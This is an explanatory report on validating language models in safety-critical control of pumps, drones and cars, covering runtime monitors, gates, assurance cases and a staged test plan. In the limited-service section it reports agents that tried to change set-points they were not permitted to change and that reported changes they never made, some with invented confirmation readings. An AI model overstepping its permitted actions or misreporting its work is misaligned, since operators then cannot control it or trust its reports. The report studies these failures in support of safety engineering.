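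Stopping a robot partway through a movement can be dangerous, for example when a factory arm is holding a hot casting. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore advises engineers to approve an exit state for each robot action in advance. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends withdrawing permission at random points in a test, comparing the robot's response with the approved plan, and recording how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator.

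The gate also takes time to run. The agreement method draws five extra samples, so it takes about six times as long as a single answer. On the Jetson board that needs 3.2 seconds for a short answer, the check would take about 19 seconds if the samples run one after another. A drone at 20 m/s would fly 384 metres in that time. Token probabilities are available immediately, which is a strong reason to prefer them on board even where agreement ranks answers slightly better.

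### Monitors that check physical limits

A runtime monitor measures quantities such as position, speed or pressure, and acts when they approach a limit. It does not assess whether the model's answer is right, so a wrong command triggers it regardless of the model's confidence.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s to let engineers try out new control software on real equipment. It combines an advanced controller that nobody fully trusts, a simple backup controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. The switch has to act before the machine reaches its safety limit, while the backup can still recover.

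If a drone is flying towards its boundary at 20 m/s, the monitor and switch need 0.3 seconds, and the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², the drone travels another 46 metres before it stops (20 × 0.3 + 20² ÷ 10). The switch must therefore begin at least 46 metres before the boundary. A tailwind that raises the speed to 25 m/s increases this distance to 70 metres, so a monitor with a fixed margin of 46 metres would let the drone cross the boundary.

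A wider margin causes more false alarms. In a 500-metre square, a 70-metre margin on every side leaves the model only 52% of the area. An engineer can reduce the loss by calculating the margin from the current speed and direction, but this makes the monitor more complicated and harder to verify.

ASTM F3269 describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers verify these simpler parts most strictly. This suits a language model, whose behaviour they cannot verify in the usual way, but the safety argument depends on the recovery function being safe from every state in which the switch might activate it.

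*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded AI Reasoning in Autonomous UAS Operations* (Alarcón Granadeno, Bernal Russell and colleagues, 2025) proposes an additional check between the model and the physical monitor, because a drone can search the wrong valley without breaking any physical limit. In the paper's example, drones look for a lost person. When a drone photographs a possible clue, such as a hat, a pipeline based on GPT-4 judges the clue's relevance and proposes an area to search.

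The envelope then compares the proposal with a probability map, which a conventional program calculates from the person's last known position, the time since then, the terrain and the typical behaviour of lost people. It accepts a proposal if the area ranks high enough and its probability is close enough to that of the best area. Borderline proposals go to a person, and the envelope rejects the rest. Before the program added the new clue to its map, the results in 360 tests were:

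| Position of the clue | Accepted | Sent to a person | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the active search area (240 tests) | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| Far from the last known position (120 tests) | 26% | 30% | 44% |

The envelope clearly responds to implausible locations. But Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues did not label each proposal as right or wrong, so the table does not show what share of errors the envelope missed or how often it raised false alarms. A distant clue may also be genuine. The acceptance thresholds loosen as the map becomes less certain, so the check is weakest where it has the least information. It took between 3 seconds and a minute on a server, which is fast enough to plan a search but too slow to avoid a tree. The team has not yet flown the system.

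### Shared errors and undetected hazards

A gate or monitor helps most when its mistakes have different causes from the model's. Two gates that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1% if their misses were independent, which would lower the residual rate in the example to 0.00012 an hour. The second gate would catch no additional errors if it missed the same ones as the first.

Using models from different companies does not ensure that their errors will be independent. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both answered 14 GPQA questions wrongly, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with about 38% expected by chance. The sample is small and some answer keys may be wrong, but a second model's agreement is evidently weaker confirmation than it appears.

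The Cognition Envelope has a similar weakness. Once the language model rates a clue as relevant, the program raises the estimated probability that the lost person is near it, and the envelope then accepts more proposals to search there. If the model wrongly connected a stranger's hat with the lost person, the mistake would affect both the proposal and the map used to check it. The PLC program and its proof failed for the same reason, since both relied on the same misreading of a sensor. In the Cognition Envelope tests, the model rejected all ten irrelevant clues. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues acknowledge the danger of shared data and suggest monitoring the quality of the evidence behind the envelope.

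Sensor errors can mislead both a physical monitor and the model, and the monitor cannot respond to a hazard that its sensors do not detect. A geofence that uses satellite position will stop a drone at the boundary, but it does not detect a paraglider inside the area or a crowd under the route. A pressure limit does not reveal that a valve is sending the wrong chemical to a tank.

These gaps can matter more than the monitor's reliability. Suppose a monitor is placed behind the gate in the worked example and fails once in 100 times when it can sense the hazard. If it could sense every hazard, the rate would fall from 0.0012 to 0.000012 an hour, close to the SIL 1 limit. If it cannot sense 10% of the hazards, the rate is 0.00013 an hour, about 11 times as high. Even if it never failed on the hazards it can sense, the rate would still be 0.00012 an hour, so the developer would gain far more from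 adding another kind of sensor than from making the same monitor more reliable.

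## The validation needed before a safety claim

A developer who has compressed a model, gated its outputs and added a downstream monitor may want to call the resulting system safe. Doing so usually means making three separate claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Common substitute that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| The method saves resources without making outputs worse | Both versions run on the same cases from the operational domain, on the final hardware, with a non-inferiority margin taken from the hazard | An almost unchanged MMLU score |
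| The gate removes hazardous outputs | The share of hazardous errors it misses, and how often it interrupts | Good ranking of right and wrong answers to exam questions |
| The whole system is safe | A tolerable rate of harm, a hazard analysis, a limit for each safeguard, and tests of the complete system | The two claims above |

A compressed model can match the original perfectly and still be unsafe if the original was unsafe. A gate can catch nearly every hazardous output and still send a drone into a fallback that fails. A system with a worse model can be safe if other equipment keeps the model's errors from causing harm. A developer who tests the compressed model directly against the system's limits doesn't need to compare it with the original, unless they want to reuse evidence from the original.

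A gate also needs the information that determines whether an output is hazardous. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of the command "Set pump speed to 45 percent" at a filling station. The rules allow it when the pump door is locked and forbid it when the door is unlocked. A gate that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

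The team tested four open models on 15 such pairs and counted a pair only if both answers were right. Without the machine's state, no model reliably told the cases apart, even with the rules in the prompt. With the state added, the models solved 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs. Ordinary accuracy was misleading because a model that always refused got 33 of the 50 test cases right but solved no pair. The test is small and the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves, but the limit they describe follows from logic, since no choice of threshold can make up for a missing sensor reading.

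### How an assurance case works

An assurance case connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it through a written argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe a strict version called Assurance 2.0, which builds the argument from five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise, for example by turning "safe" into a maximum rate of injury.
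- Substitution replaces a claim with another that implies it, such as a claim about a simulator that matches the plant.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, often one for each hazard.
- Calculation derives one figure from others.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a test result or document to the claim it supports.

The smaller claims in a step should together imply the larger one. A side-claim states any condition this depends on, for example that the list of hazards is complete.

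According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), evidence must also distinguish a claim from its negation. A favourable result gives little support to a claim if it would be almost as likely were the claim false. As an invented example, suppose an engineer is 50% sure that a compressed model is good enough for its task. If 90% of good compressed models and 80% of bad ones keep their MMLU score, an unchanged score raises the engineer's confidence only to 53%. Passing a closed-loop test that 80% of good models and 5% of bad ones pass would raise it to 94%.

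Reviewers then look for defeaters, specific doubts that would undermine the argument if true. One example is that the model and the emergency trip use the same pressure sensor. The team has to refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a residual risk. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists untreated hazards and personal bias among the usual sources of doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard form for each doubt, with entries for its triggering event, monitoring and remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that the operator may have to change the system or take it offline if a doubt proves justified after deployment.

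*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), applies this approach to machine learning. It divides the work on a learned component into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system and its environment in eight stages, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes it as sitting above AMLAS. The data and learning stages are difficult for the buyer of a pretrained language model, who usually has no records of how the developer trained it. The buyer's safety case must therefore rely more on verification and on the rest of the system.

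### A pump station: function, hazards and limits

This example, with invented figures, goes through each stage of validation. A station pumps drinking water from a tank into a town's network on a fixed timetable. To save energy, the utility installs a 4-bit language model on a computer at the station. Every 15 minutes the model reads the pressure, flow, tank level, weather forecast and notices of local events, and proposes a pump speed. A gate checks the model's confidence and calculates the pressure that the proposed speed would produce in current conditions. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a similar check for a water treatment plant, where software evaluates each of a language model's proposals before acting on it.

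If the gate passes the speed, the station's PLC applies it; otherwise, the pumps continue to follow the timetable. A hard-wired pressure switch cuts power to the pumps at 100 pounds per square inch (psi), whatever the PLC is doing.

**Function and domain.** The utility describes what the model may do, in which conditions, and what it must not be used for. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask applicants about such excluded uses. For this station, they include firefighting, periods when a pump is under repair and any time a sensor is offline. The description is good enough when the PLC can determine from its own signals whether the station is inside the domain, and returns to the timetable when it is not.

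In a **hazard analysis**, the team traces each kind of model error to the harm it could cause. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this one of the hardest and most failure-prone parts of safety engineering. They report that investigators trace failures in aircraft systems to requirements that did not deal properly with a hazard, and that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements.

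A pump speed of 90% gives a pressure of 60 psi at breakfast, when many taps are open. At three in the morning, the same speed can push the pressure past 100 psi because little water leaves the network. If the gate allows that speed and the pressure switch then fails, an old main may burst and injure someone. A fixed limit on pump speed would not help, since 90% is normal for part of the day.

Running the pumps too slowly creates a different hazard. If pressure falls below about 20 psi, dirty water can enter the pipes through leaks, and fire hydrants may not work. The pressure switch does not protect against this, and it causes the same problem whenever it stops the pumps. The team therefore adds a rule to the PLC: when pressure falls to 35 psi, the PLC returns control to the timetable and starts a standby pump.

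*WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows, in a simulated network with the same two limits, that one such hazard can fall while the other rises. Its system combines a language model that forecasts demand with a smaller trained controller. Compared with the simulator's built-in rules, the system cut violations of the upper limit from 93.5% to 7.6% but raised violations of the lower limit from 3.1% to 15.0%. The average pressure error fell by more than 95%, so a utility that looked only at the average would have missed the extra periods of low pressure. The built-in rules were a weak comparison, though, and the system did better on both limits than the trained controller alone.

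Wen and colleagues also argue that a language model should set targets and leave pump speeds to a specialised controller. That would remove part of the high-pressure hazard by design. In this example, however, the station's old motor drives accept only speed commands.

The hazard analysis is complete enough to proceed when every path from a model error to an injury has either a named safeguard or a residual risk that the utility has accepted. People who know the station but did not write the analysis should also have looked for anything it missed.

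**Integrity allocation.** The utility then sets a limit for each safeguard.

1. It tolerates one injury from high pressure in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year.
2. If the pressure switch fails when needed, someone is hurt in 1 case out of 20.
3. If the switch is needed once a year, it may fail at most once in 500 times (0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002), which is in the SIL 2 band.
4. Other causes, such as a jammed valve, use up half of those yearly demands. The model and gate together may therefore cause one demand in two years, or one in about 70,000 proposals.

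The allocation is acceptable if the combined limits stay within the tolerable rate and the switch shares no sensor, power supply or software with the model, gate or PLC. The low-pressure hazard needs its own calculation.

### The frozen configuration and the test set

Before the final tests, the team freezes the system: the model's weights, the 4-bit conversion, the prompt, the gate's threshold, the software and the computer. It chooses the threshold using separate data, because a threshold tuned on the test cases would look better than it is.

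The prompt matters as much as the other items. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) gave four models a written description of a real air-drying plant and tested them on tasks from its records. When they shuffled the sentences in the description, the average score fell from 0.777 to 0.685, although every fact was still there. The team can accept the frozen version when a colleague rebuilds it from the written record and gets the same speeds for 1,000 stored inputs, except for differences that also appear between repeated runs of the same build.

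The domain test set takes its ordinary cases from the station's own records. The team adds rare cases, such as a burst main, a failed pump, a street festival, a frozen pressure reading and an hour-old tank level reading. The team also adds pairs of cases like those of Taukoor and colleagues, in which the same speed is safe in one state of the network and dangerous in another.

Validation must not let a good average score hide a dangerous failure. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to industrial advice from language models. It evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because a model can identify a fault correctly and still recommend something dangerous. An action that fails any hard check, such as one on authority or physical consequences, gets no overall score. Holding the current state or calling a person can be the right answer. Misra and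 colleagues add that passing does not certify safety.

The number of test cases for a rare event should depend on how often the event happens. Suppose burst mains affect 20 proposals a year, and the team allows 0.05 hazardous speeds a year in those cases, a tenth of the model's yearly limit. The model and gate may then fail in at most one of every 400 burst-main cases, and by the 3/n bound the team needs 1,200 different ones without a hazardous speed. The team sets the pass mark for each category with a similar calculation.

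### From simulation to limited service

**Closed-loop simulation.** The frozen system now controls a simulated network. The team also injects faults: stuck, swapped or drifting sensor readings, late or missing answers, and lost connections.

If the gate passed no speed that would trip the pressure switch in six simulated years, the team could conclude with 95% confidence that it passes fewer than one every two years on average. The test would require 210,240 proposals, or about eight days of computing at 3.2 seconds per answer. The team should aim well below the limit, because a system at half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test. If the model alone proposed a hazardous speed ten times a year, the gate would have to catch all of the roughly 60 proposed over the six years.

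After each injected fault, the station must also return to the timetable before the pressure leaves its limits. The team must replace the model with a program that always proposes the most dangerous speed the PLC accepts, bypass the gate, and show that the remaining safeguards still prevent harm. If they do, the station's safety depends much less on the model.

These results are only as reliable as the simulator, so the team first checks the simulated pressures against the station's records, including those from past bursts and power cuts. EPANET, the simulator that Wen and colleagues used, does not model the brief pressure surges after a sudden pump stop, so the team needs another tool for those.

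A **hardware-in-the-loop test** runs the real PLC, model computer and pressure switch on a bench. A simulator supplies the electrical signals that the sensors would send and reads the commands that would go to the pumps. The test can reveal wiring mistakes, overheating, slow answers and scans that overrun, none of which appear in software-only tests.

The PLC must discard every answer that arrives after its deadline, and a flood of messages from the model must not delay a scan. The switch must cut the power in all 1,500 trials, enough to support its limit of one failure in 500. At one trial a minute, this takes 25 hours, which is too short to show how the switch ages. The utility therefore also needs failure data for the parts and a schedule of repeat tests at the station.

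The model then runs in shadow operation at the station, receiving live data while the timetable still controls the pumps. The team logs each proposal and uses the simulator to work out what effect it would have had. A full year covers peak demand in summer and burst pipes in winter.

A year of shadow operation in which no hazardous proposal passed the gate would show only that the rate is below three a year, which is six times the limit. Shadow operation is only an open-loop test, and its purpose is to check the assumptions behind the simulation. The team accepts the result if no hazardous speed passed, the gate withheld about as many proposals as predicted, and live inputs stayed within the range of the test set. It adds any surprises to the test set.

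In **limited service**, the model controls one pump while an operator is on site, and must keep the pump's speed within 10% of the timetable's. Joo and Kim's live trials at the air-drying plant are an example of such a stage. Their agents could change one set-point per run, through a fixed software layer that checked the permitted range, the size of each step and the total change. The agents brought the plant to its target in 12 of 14 runs, but the layer refused 25 of their 61 commands. In 15 cases, the agent had tried to change a set-point it was not allowed to change.

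In at least four runs, the agents reported changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, some with invented confirmation readings. The utility should therefore judge this stage by the PLC's log and never by the model's summary. A reasonable criterion is six months in which no passed speed trips the switch, every return to the timetable works, and operators can take over without help. The utility then widens the permitted range in steps and repeats the check at each step.

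### Monitoring and triggers for re-validation

The conditions a system is approved for will change over its lifetime, so *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring for changes in its environment. The utility decides in advance which events will reopen the safety case.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New weights, prompt, threshold, software or computer | Repeat the work from freezing onwards |
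| New pump, main or housing estate | Repeat the work from function and domain onwards |
| More than 1% of a week's inputs fall outside the test set's range | Extend the test set and repeat the simulation |
| The gate withholds over twice, or under half, the predicted share | Find the cause and retest the gate |
| A passed speed trips the pressure switch | Return to the timetable until the team has explained it |
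| The same happens twice within a year | Withdraw the model and review the whole case |
| The pressure switch fails a scheduled test | Stop the model's control until the switch is repaired |

A single trip does not prove the safety case wrong. Even if the model and gate exactly met their limit of one demand in two years, the chance of at least one demand in any given year would be 39%. The chance of two or more would be 9%, so a second trip within a year is a strong reason to doubt the original estimate. The monitoring plan is ready when each trigger has a measurable threshold and a named person who must respond, and staff have practised returning to the timetable.

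### What changes for a drone and for a car

The power-line drone described earlier would go through the same stages, but its model sends a command every three seconds. That is 300 times as often as the pump model, so each command must be 300 times less likely to be hazardous to give the same hourly rate. The SAIL sets the limit on that rate, and because it depends partly on who is below, the domain has to include the population along the route.

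A drone's nearest equivalent of the pressure switch is an independent device that ends the flight. A false activation brings the drone down, possibly onto someone, whereas at the station it causes low water pressure. The operator therefore needs a limit for false activations as well as for missed ones. In shadow operation, the model can log its waypoints while the autopilot flies an approved route. Limited service can begin over land where only the crew are present.

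A car's fallback, unlike the pressure switch, has to perceive the road and steer, so it probably contains machine learning and needs its own validation. A developer cannot list everything that other road users might do. If the target is one death in 10 million hours, no shadow operation before launch could be long enough to show that the car meets it. The safety case must therefore combine scenario tests, simulation, a gradual launch and the measurements in service that UL 4600 requires. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) proposes reusable arguments for cars driven by vision-language-action models. Developers may save effort by using these arguments but would still have to gather the evidence.

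### Three positions on language models and safety

Language models should be kept out of safety functions, a position CISA and its partner agencies hold for industrial plants. The models fabricate information, and under current guidance a general-purpose one would probably fall into the technology class that has no accepted method of safety validation. A safety function such as stopping a pump at 100 psi also doesn't benefit from language processing, and a pressure switch does it more predictably.

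The rule is easy to apply, but it misses some risks. The pump model is outside the safety function, yet it can still increase how often the switch has to work. The rule could also exclude useful applications. EASA notes that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit that conventional methods could not achieve. A model that detects a person in a drone's landing area might be one of them, since no pressure switch or geofence can do the same job.

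Language models can be allowed to operate behind a verified monitor. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach when engineers cannot fully understand a component. Checking a result is often much simpler than producing it, so most of the safety argument can be based on a small, well-understood monitor. Taukoor and colleagues likewise want a final check against fixed rules and trusted sensor values. The Simplex architecture and ASTM F3269 are based on the same idea.

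A guard enforces only the requirements written for it. If most serious failures come from missing or wrong requirements, as Bloomfield and Rushby report for aircraft, even a perfectly built guard could miss a serious hazard. More elaborate guards also become hard to verify. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues, who proposed the Cognition Envelope for search drones, list "verifying the verifier" as an open problem and want developers to test the envelope as rigorously as the system it checks. They know of no standard for assuring such an envelope. The approach also requires a safe state that the guard can reach in time.

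EASA's position is that the model itself should be qualified when people rely on an aviation tool's outputs without a full independent check. Its learning assurance applies similar thinking to models on board. ED-324/ARP6983 and AMLAS also call for evidence about the learned component. Some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, have no simple check, so the quality of the model unavoidably matters. Better evidence about the model also helps when there is a guard, because fewer errors then reach the guard.

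For large pretrained models, this route is mostly a plan, because the relevant standards are unfinished and buyers seldom have the training records. Bloomfield and Rushby think random testing, attempts to provoke failures and other black-box methods can give only very low confidence. At least part of the work would also have to be repeated after every update to a qualified model.

Each of these positions suits a different kind of system, so they conflict less than they appear to. For the pump station, the best choice is to keep the model out of the pressure switch and have the PLC check the speeds the model proposes, so that nobody has to prove the model is highly reliable. Much the same plan can work for a drone if its geofence and landing system are good enough. But if a car relies on a model to understand the road, the model itself has to be shown to be reliable, and there is no accepted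 way yet to do that for a general-purpose language model.

### Cost, hosted models and independent assessors

Computing is a small part of the cost of validation. The simulation in the example takes about eight days on one board, and the trials of the switch take a little over one day. Shadow operation and limited service take at least 18 months, and the hazard analysis, test cases and reviews need skilled people. For a single small station, validation could easily cost more than the saved electricity is worth.

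An owner of many similar stations can reuse the test bench, the simulator and much of the safety argument across them. Bloomfield and Rushby favour approved template arguments for this purpose. Each station would still need its own domain description, hazard analysis and shadow period. A cheaper option is to run the model in the office and have it suggest a better timetable, which an engineer checks before use. The owner would lose some of the saving, but no model would control the pumps.

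A vendor that hosts a model can change the weights, the compression or the hidden instructions without telling the customer. The customer then can't freeze the configuration, so any test result may describe a system that no longer exists. CISA advises plant owners to have vendors disclose where a model runs and report any sign that it gives improper advice. It also suggests asking whether the product can work on site and reserving the right to switch AI features off. For a safety claim, the contract should also fix the model version and require notice before any change.

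Repeated tests are a weak substitute for such a contract. Even if the utility sent 1,000 stored inputs to the model every day and got the same answers, up to about 3 in 1,000 proposals could still have changed. That is about 105 changed proposals a year, while the model and gate are allowed to cause only one demand on the switch every two years. An open model running on the utility's own computer avoids this problem and may be good enough. In Joo and Kim's tests on plant records, a 9-billion-parameter model given the plant description scored 0.737, while a model with about 750 billion parameters scored 0.672 without the description. If the utility must use a hosted model, it should rely on safeguards that have passed the test with the deliberately dangerous program.

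IEC 61508 and UL 4600 require independent assessment of the result, while the EU AI Act would let the provider of the pump model do its own assessment. EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask early what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment, because few have experts in every relevant field.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the tables of measures in standards such as IEC 61508 are insufficient for AI-based safety functions, and proposes assurance cases as a basis for audits. The pump station's assessor could come from a certification body, another utility or a university. The assessor should understand water networks and machine learning, and should not report to the project's manager or earn more if the system passes. The assessor also needs access to the frozen system and the full record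 of failures, and the right to run tests that the developer has not seen.

A language model can help sort test results but should not be the independent assessor. Joo and Kim used one model to score their agents' answers and a second to check the scores. They had to replace the second model after finding that it had been exposed to their notes.
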